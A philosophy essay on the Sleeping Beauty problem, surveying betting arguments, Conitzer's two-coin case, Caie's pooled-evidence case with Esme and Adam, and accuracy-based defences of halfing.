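If halfers accept the disagreement, an outsider can profit from it. Conitzer calls the trade trivial and gives no prices, but the following ones work. Whenever Beauty and her friend meet, the outsider sells Beauty a ticket for 45 cents that pays $1 if the coin landed heads, which she values at 50 cents. The outsider also buys a ticket on the same terms from the friend for 40 cents, which he values at about 33 cents. The outsider keeps 5 cents however the coin landed, because on heads the friend's dollar covers the payment to Beauty, and on tails neither ticket pays.

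This alone doesn't show that anybody is irrational, since a bookmaker can do the same to any two people who disagree. It is more revealing to see who pays. Over 400 runs of the experiment, the expected gains and losses are:

| | 100 meetings after heads | 200 meetings after tails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | +$55 | −$90 | −$35 |
| Friend | −$60 | +$80 | +$20 |
| Outsider | +$5 | +$10 | +$15 |

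The friend makes a profit. Beauty pays for his winnings as well as the outsider's, and she would still lose if she bought directly from the friend at 42 cents.

Halfers have a standard reply to arguments of this kind, such as Christopher Hitchcock's. In his set of bets, Beauty pays 15 on Sunday for a ticket worth 30 on tails, and at every waking she pays 10 for a ticket worth 20 on heads. She loses 5 however the coin lands, because on tails she buys the losing ticket twice. The reply, which Arntzenius gave, is that anyone betting on a fair coin, knowing that the bet would count twice on tails, would bet as if the probability of heads were 1/3 while still believing it was 1/2.

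A halfer can make use of this point by adopting evidential decision theory, which tells her to judge an option by what she should expect on learning that she has taken it. If she buys a ticket now, she should expect that on tails she also buys one at her other waking. She would then gain 10 on heads and lose 20 on tails, so with credence 1/2 in each she declines.

This defence fails at the meeting. The friend is awake on only one day, so each run has at most one meeting and Beauty buys at most one ticket. She gains 55 cents on heads or loses 45 on tails. At credence 1/2 she will buy whether she follows evidential decision theory or causal decision theory, under which she considers only what her choice brings about. She also can't complain that the outsider is exploiting private information, as she might if somebody offered her bets only on Mondays, because both she and the outsider know only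 that she and the friend have met.

The outsider can profit from Beauty without involving the friend. On Sunday, Beauty knows that a third of the runs with a meeting are heads runs, so she should be willing to sell the outsider, for 40 cents, a ticket that pays $1 on heads, with the sale void if there is no meeting. At the meeting, she disagrees with her Sunday estimate and buys an identical ticket for 45 cents. She has then lost 5 cents, whether the coin landed heads or tails.

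This objection depends on all the losses falling on one person, as they do in Beauty's case. In Gao's cloning version, about half of your own meetings with your friend follow heads, so over 500 meetings you would pay $225 for your tickets and collect $250. The losses would fall on your copies, who meet your friend only after tails. A halfer about cloning can thus say that she does well with a credence of 1/2, if she doesn't mind what happens to the copies.

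Following the Halfer Rule protects Beauty at the meeting, since with credence 1/3 in heads she won't pay 45 cents. But if she also relies on evidential decision theory, other bets will lose her money. Conitzer constructs a set of them for a variant with coloured rooms, which he notes is arguably equivalent to Technicolor Beauty. In a version adapted to the meeting, Beauty pays 20 on Sunday for a ticket worth 42 on heads. At each waking, with or without her friend, she can pay 24 for a ticket worth 33 on tails. Her credence in tails is 2/3 whether or not he is there, and she takes buying now as a sign that she also buys at her other waking if there is one. Her expected gain is (2/3 × 18) − (1/3 × 24) = 4, so she buys. On heads she gains 22 and loses 24, and on tails she loses 20 and gains 18, so she loses 2 either way.

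Thirders who accept evidential decision theory also lose money on these bets, and Conitzer directs the argument at that theory, not at halfing. Halfers need the theory more, however, because without it they lose money on Hitchcock's bets.

*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) says that betting arguments generally favour thirders, but it also describes a game by James Shaw, who argues that the halfer chooses correctly in it and the thirder doesn't, under either decision theory. Schwarz concedes that bets can exploit a halfer. He argues that Beauty's memory loss prevents her from revising her beliefs in the ideal way, so it is no surprise that somebody can make money from her. He also offers bets that a thirder would lose. His reply may be a fair answer to Hitchcock, but it is less satisfying at the meeting, where a thirder with the same memory loss would decline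 the ticket.

### Replies to the two-coin case

No published reply seems to address Conitzer's example directly. In a 2023 draft of their paper, Button and colleagues list it with similar cases by Dorr and Titelbaum and grant that a follower of the Halfer Rule can "bite the bullet" by insisting that the extra information changes the problem. They then offer a case meant to make that response harder to accept. Beauty wakes on both days, and the researchers toss each of two numbered coins twice. If a coin's first toss is tails, its number never appears on her screen. If it is heads, the second toss determines which of the two days the number appears on. When Beauty sees no number, the Halfer Rule gives her credence 3/7 that coin 1 first landed heads. When she sees only the number 2, it gives her 1/3. The coins are independent, so it is hard to see why information about coin 2 should affect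 her credence about coin 1 at all, let alone by different amounts.

In a related case that has drawn a reply, Titelbaum adds a coin toss on Tuesday that affects nothing, and asks how confident Beauty should be on waking that *today's* coin will land heads. A halfer must give a figure above 1/2, even though the coin is fair. She has credence 1/2 that Monday's coin lands heads, in which case today is Monday and today's coin lands heads. She also has some credence that today is Tuesday and Tuesday's coin lands heads. If she divides her credence evenly between the two tails wakings, she has credence 1/4 that today is Tuesday, which adds 1/8 for a total of 5/8.

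Pust, in *No Double-Halfer Embarrassment*, accepts the figure but denies that it embarrasses double halfers in particular. Reasoning from the chance that a fair toss lands heads gives 1/2, while reasoning from the chances of the different ways the whole experiment could go gives 5/8. Neither starting point is more specific than the other, so in Pust's view known chances don't settle what anyone's credence should be. Ackermans (2025), in *A double-halfer embarrassment*, replies that the calculation behind 5/8 assumes a credence of 1/2 in Monday's coin landing heads, which thirders deny.

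A defender of the Halfer Rule could try Pust's strategy on Conitzer's coins. The chance that the coins match is 1/3 among experiments in which Beauty sees heads at least once, but 1/2 among wakings that show heads, and the defender could say that neither figure has priority. This would weaken the complaint that 1/3 ignores the known chances. But it would not explain why Beauty should stay at 1/3 until the researchers announce what day it is, when she knows that either announcement will move her to 1/2.

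## Caie's case: people who have pooled everything they know

When Beauty meets her friend in Pittard's case, thirders agree with the friend and most kinds of halfer do not. Caie's *Agreement and Updating For Self-Locating Belief* describes a case in which thirders also disagree with someone, so the problem isn't limited to halfers. Caie doesn't mention Pittard, but he asks nearly the same question: can two rational people who have told each other everything be bound to disagree about a coin? Benton (2020) reviews Pittard's later book, *Disagreement, Deference, and Religious Commitment*, and Bogardus and Burton (2023), in *Some Reluctant Skepticism about Rational Insight*, criticise its account of rational insight, but both discuss religious disagreement, not Sleeping Beauty.

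### What ideal pooling should achieve

Suppose two perfectly rational people, each fully aware of their own knowledge, talk until neither could say anything the other would find informative. Caie calls them epistemic confidants. According to his principle of Permissible Agreement, at least one rational way of updating beliefs guarantees that epistemic confidants who both use it will have the same credence in every proposition about what the world is like, such as that a coin landed heads.

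This is weaker than the principle Pittard thinks halfers must give up. It doesn't specify how much weight to give another person's view, and permissivists can accept it, because confidants who update in different rational ways may still disagree. Anyone who rejects it must hold that, for every rational way of updating, some confidants who all follow it will still disagree. That view is very close to robust perspectivalism.

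Caie derives Permissible Agreement from two further principles. Confidant Symmetry holds that the evidence of epistemic confidants supports any proposition about the world to the same degree for each of them. The rationale is that evidence for heads is a consideration in favour of heads, and people can tell each other what considerations they have. Weak Evidentialism holds that at least one rational way of updating gives people the same credence in a proposition whenever their evidence supports it equally. Confidants who update this way will therefore agree about heads.

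Caie can prove the result for people with no self-locating beliefs. Once each knows exactly what the other knows, they have the same knowledge, and if they conditionalize the same initial probabilities on it, they get the same answer. People with self-locating beliefs can't share all their knowledge, because only Adam can know "I am Adam." Caie therefore defines confidants more exactly, as people who have common knowledge of what each of them knows (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on) and common knowledge that each has perfect insight into his or her own state of mind. He shows that some initial probabilities still guarantee agreement under this definition, but neither the standard thirder nor the standard halfer uses them.

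### Esme and Adam

Esme goes to sleep on Sunday in a red room, and the experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday. If it lands tails, they also make a perfect duplicate of her, put the duplicate in a blue room, and wake them both on Monday. Whoever wakes keeps her eyes shut at first, so she doesn't know whether she is Esme or the duplicate. Then she opens her eyes and learns which she is from the colour of the room. Adam sits awake in a third room throughout. He knows the rules but not how the coin landed, and he and Esme can predict each other's thoughts so well that each always knows what the other knows.

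Adam's credence in Heads should stay at 1/2, because nothing he learns is evidence about how the coin landed. He was certain all along that he would be following Esme's thoughts on Monday. Beauty's friend, by contrast, learned something when he met her, because he might have woken to find her asleep.

Esme's situation has the same structure as Beauty's. With her eyes shut, she has one possible position if the coin landed heads and two if it landed tails. Seeing red rules out one of the tails positions, just as learning that it is Monday does for Beauty. Caie argues that a person's answer to the original problem should therefore also apply to Esme's. Adam's presence shouldn't change it, since she could have imagined such an observer anyway.

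| Credence in Heads | Esme, eyes shut | Esme, seeing the red room | Adam, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Lewisian halfer | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If Esme is a thirder, she disagrees with Adam until she opens her eyes, and if she is a Lewisian, she disagrees with him from then on. Given Caie's account of pooling, both standard answers therefore conflict with Permissible Agreement, and he is inclined to reject them and keep the principle. If Esme is a double halfer, she agrees with Adam at both stages.

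So thirders can't use Pittard's case against halfers without explaining why their own disagreement with Adam is any better. Double halfers also have a disagreement to explain, since those who follow Gao agree with Adam but disagree with the friend.

It is hard for anyone to avoid disagreement altogether. Suppose that, while Esme's eyes are still shut, a visitor picks the red or the blue room at random and finds somebody in it. As in Gao's cloning case, the visitor's credence in Heads should be 1/3, and so should Adam's once he hears what the visitor found. The woman in the room thinks a visit to her was equally likely however the coin landed, so she won't change her credence if she is an ordinary thirder or halfer. A thirder stays at 1/3 and so disagrees with Adam before the visit, while a halfer stays at 1/2 and disagrees with him after it. To agree with him both times, she would have to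 drop from 1/2 to 1/3 because of the visit. The Halfer Rule requires this, but it gives the wrong answer about Conitzer's two coins.

A thirder might resist the step from Beauty to Esme. In *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*, Builes discusses a way to do this, which he takes from Brian Kierland and Bradley Monton. Suppose a person aims to minimize the total error of her own credences. If the coin lands tails, Beauty's error counts twice, because both wakings are hers, so her best credence is 1/3. Esme's error counts only once, because the duplicate is somebody else, so her best credence is 1/2. Esme then agrees with Adam but no longer with the visitor. Builes objects that this makes a rational credence depend on whether two wakings belong to the same person. Philosophers have long argued about personal identity in cases of duplication and teleportation, and it would be strange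 if Esme had to settle that argument before forming a view about the coin.

### A stricter account of pooling

Caie considers another reply for thirders, which accepts the analogy but adds a requirement for being confidants. Each must also know, in the first person, that the others know what she herself thinks. With her eyes shut, Esme knows that Adam knows what Esme thinks, but not that he knows what *she* thinks, because for all she knows she is the duplicate, and Adam isn't sure that there is a duplicate. On this account the two aren't yet confidants, so a thirder can disagree with Adam without violating Permissible Agreement. The reply doesn't help Lewisian halfers, because their disagreement starts after Esme has opened her eyes and knows who she is.

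The stricter account doesn't help halfers at the meeting with the friend either, because Beauty knows that the friend knows what she thinks, even though she may not know what day it is.

Caie objects to the account with a version of the case in which Esme and Adam can talk before she opens her eyes. Both wear earphones, and a computer relays what each of them says in an automated voice. If there is a duplicate, she wears earphones too. She says exactly what Esme says at the same time, so the computer can relay their words to Adam as a single report. They talk at a normal pace until neither has anything informative to add. Esme still doesn't know who she is, so under the stricter account they still aren't confidants. A defender of that account must claim that, after all this talk, they have failed to share their evidence about the coin. Caie finds this implausible, though he doesn't claim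 to have refuted it.

The objection has some force, but the conversation is peculiar. The computer has to hide from Adam whether he is talking to one person or two, because otherwise he would know how the coin had landed. A thirder could reasonably say that a channel built to conceal this is a poor test of whether evidence can be shared. If she is right, she can attribute her disagreement with Adam to imperfect communication, whereas the halfer and the friend disagree face to face.

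### Evidence that nobody else can have

Anyone who thinks confidants can be required to disagree has to give up at least one of the principles behind Permissible Agreement. Giving up Confidant Symmetry means accepting that some evidence about the world can't be shared, even in principle, which Caie calls a radical conclusion.

The LessWrong post *Sleeping Beauty* defends a view of this kind in terms close to Gao's, arguing that Beauty's "this awakening" has a meaning her friend can't adopt. A companion post, *Perspective Reasoning and the Sleeping Beauty Problem*, by the pseudonymous writer Dadadarren, offers this as an explanation of the disagreement Pittard pointed out.

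As part of this explanation, Dadadarren rejects any mixing of two ways of reasoning. A person can reason from her own standpoint, where "I" and "now" need no further description, or as an impartial observer, to whom all people and all days are alike. Dadadarren holds that Beauty can't sensibly ask how probable it is that today is Monday, because "today" belongs to the first way of reasoning, while treating Monday and Tuesday as equal candidates belongs to the second. Since she has no such probability to revise, her credence in heads can stay at 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday.

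Several readers of the posts objected to this, with good reason. One imagined a sealed envelope in front of Beauty with the day written inside, and thought she must have some degree of confidence about which day is written there. Another proposed a ticket, sold at every waking, that pays $1 if it is Monday. Over many experiments two out of three tickets would pay, so a fair price is about 67 cents. Dadadarren replies that betting arguments depend on too many assumptions, such as how many bets Beauty can make per toss. This may weaken the argument for 67 cents, but it doesn't show that her question about the day has no answer.

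Another reader, a double halfer, denied that there was any disagreement to explain. This reader held that Beauty should move to 1/3 when she meets her friend, as under the Halfer Rule. If she wakes alone, she should stay at 1/2, because she can't tell whether she meets him on the other day. But then she knows before she looks round the room that her credence may fall but can't rise, which is a milder form of the fault Conitzer found in the Halfer Rule.

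According to Hare's perspectival realism, one person's experiences are present in a way that nobody else's are. Such a private fact might explain why two people differ over who or when they are, but it is much harder to see how it could give Beauty private evidence about a coin. As Conitzer noted, anybody can settle a bet on the coin by looking at it, which is not true of the dispute between Hare's two people.

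### Rational credence and what the evidence supports

The alternative is to give up Weak Evidentialism. Two people's evidence might then support heads equally while rationality requires different credences of them. Caie sketches one version, in which a person should adopt the credence that would be most accurate on average across all the positions in which somebody has exactly her knowledge. He measures error by the square of the distance between a credence and the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0. With her eyes shut, Esme has one heads position and two tails positions, so a credence of h in Heads has an average error of

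[(1 − h)² + h² + h²] ÷ 3,

which is smallest when h is 1/3. Adam has one position of each kind. His average error is [(1 − h)² + h²] ÷ 2, which is smallest at 1/2. They should therefore disagree, even if their evidence is equally strong. Lewisian halfers can't use this defence, because once Esme sees the red room she also has one position of each kind, and 1/2 does better than 2/3. Caie himself would rather keep evidentialism and reject the rule.

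Schwarz also judges credences by their accuracy, but from Beauty's standpoint on Sunday, when she knows that the belief she forms overnight will occur once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. He weights heads and tails by their probabilities and splits the weight for tails equally between its two wakings. The heads waking therefore gets a weight of 1/2 and each tails waking gets 1/4, and credences that match these weights are the most accurate on average.

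If each tails waking counted in full, the best credence in Heads would be 1/3. Schwarz argues against counting this way with the case of Fred. A machine will teleport Fred to one moon if a coin lands heads and to two moons if it lands tails. If every copy counts in full, Fred should wake up more confident of tails just because tails produces more copies of him. By the same reasoning, people should grow steadily more confident of any theory of physics on which they keep splitting into copies, even if they never observe anything surprising.

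Yet Schwarz accepts that Beauty's evidence, when she wakes, supports Heads only to degree 1/3. The rules of the experiment give no reason to favour any of the four combinations of day and outcome, and being awake excludes only Heads-Tuesday. Her friend was equally likely to be there in each of the three remaining combinations, so after they meet her evidence still supports 1/3, as does his. He adopts that credence, but she stays at 1/2 because that is the result of the best update available to someone who may lose her memory. This explains their disagreement without assuming that either has evidence the other can't have.

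This explains more than an appeal to private evidence does, but it leaves Beauty in an odd position. She grants that her evidence favours tails by two to one, yet she still thinks heads and tails equally likely. It is also unclear whether she and her friend are both *maximally* rational, which Pittard's conclusion requires. Schwarz presents his rule as one for non-ideal circumstances, though he doubts that being unsure of one's own memory makes a person less than ideally rational.

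The account also works less well for cloning than for memory loss. Schwarz thinks Fred's evidence arguably supports 1/2 when he wakes, because on heads there is no second Fred who might have been asleep. A visitor who chose one of the moons at random and found a Fred there would have evidence that supports 1/3. Their evidence would then differ as well as their credences, and a halfer would again have to explain why they can't share that evidence.

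Ackermans objects that Schwarz's rule is sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. Schwarz supposes that Beauty forgets Monday only if the coin lands tails. In Lewis's version she forgets it in any case, and in Elga's she forgets every waking. If she forgets Monday even on heads, then her beliefs on Wednesday, when the experiment is over, also come straight from Sunday's, so Wednesday takes a share of the weight:

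| Version | Weight of Heads-Monday | Weight of each Tails waking | Credence in Heads on waking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarz | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Lewis | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Elga | 1/4 | 1/6 | 3/7 |

What Beauty will remember on Wednesday seems to have no bearing on what she should think on Monday. Ackermans makes the problem worse with an experiment in which tails means a million wakings, each followed by memory loss. The researchers tell Beauty the date as soon as she wakes, except on the first Monday and Tuesday. When she wakes and nobody tells her the date, she has the same three possible positions as before. But the rule has spread the weight for tails over a million days, so her credence in Heads should be about 0.999998.

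Ackermans suggests that Lewisians could repair their rule by averaging only over wakings that Beauty can't tell apart. This gives 1/2 in all these versions. It also gives Lewisians an answer to Ackermans's own argument about lucid dreams, because the repaired rule recommends 1/2 to a Beauty who hasn't dreamt and 1/3 to one who has. But the repaired rule conflicts with evidentialism. Beauty would have dreamt however the coin landed, so her memory of the dream is no evidence about the coin, and the two Beauties have the same relevant evidence but different rational credences. Ackermans adds that a Beauty who hasn't dreamt can work out what she would have concluded if she had. If that conclusion would have been fully rational, it is hard to see why she shouldn't adopt it now.

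Even the repaired rule may not lead to 1/2. From Sunday's standpoint, the most accurate credence for a Beauty who has learned that it is Monday is 1/2, but a Lewisian will have moved to 2/3 by then. Ackermans calculates that if, on Sunday, she allows for this later error and gives it as much weight as her error on waking, she should wake with a credence of about 0.42. A Lewisian could instead follow Schwarz in counting only the beliefs that result directly from Sunday's update. Schwarz points out that averaging over a person's whole future has absurd results elsewhere. If a coin toss decided whether you would die soon after waking or live for many years, averaging would require you to wake up confident that you were about to die.

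Builes defends halfing without relying on what Beauty believed on Sunday. He argues from time-slice rationality, the view that what a person should believe now doesn't depend directly on what she believed at other times, and that her beliefs at other times should matter to her only as other people's beliefs do. Beauty should then care only about the accuracy of her present belief. Since she doesn't know which waking this is, she has to average over the wakings she might be in within each possible world, and Builes takes this to lead to double halfing and the Halfer Rule. Ackermans lists Pittard's chapter among the problems for double halfers, but a Beauty who follows the Halfer Rule avoids this problem because she agrees with both Adam and her friend. She still goes wrong about Conitzer's two coins.
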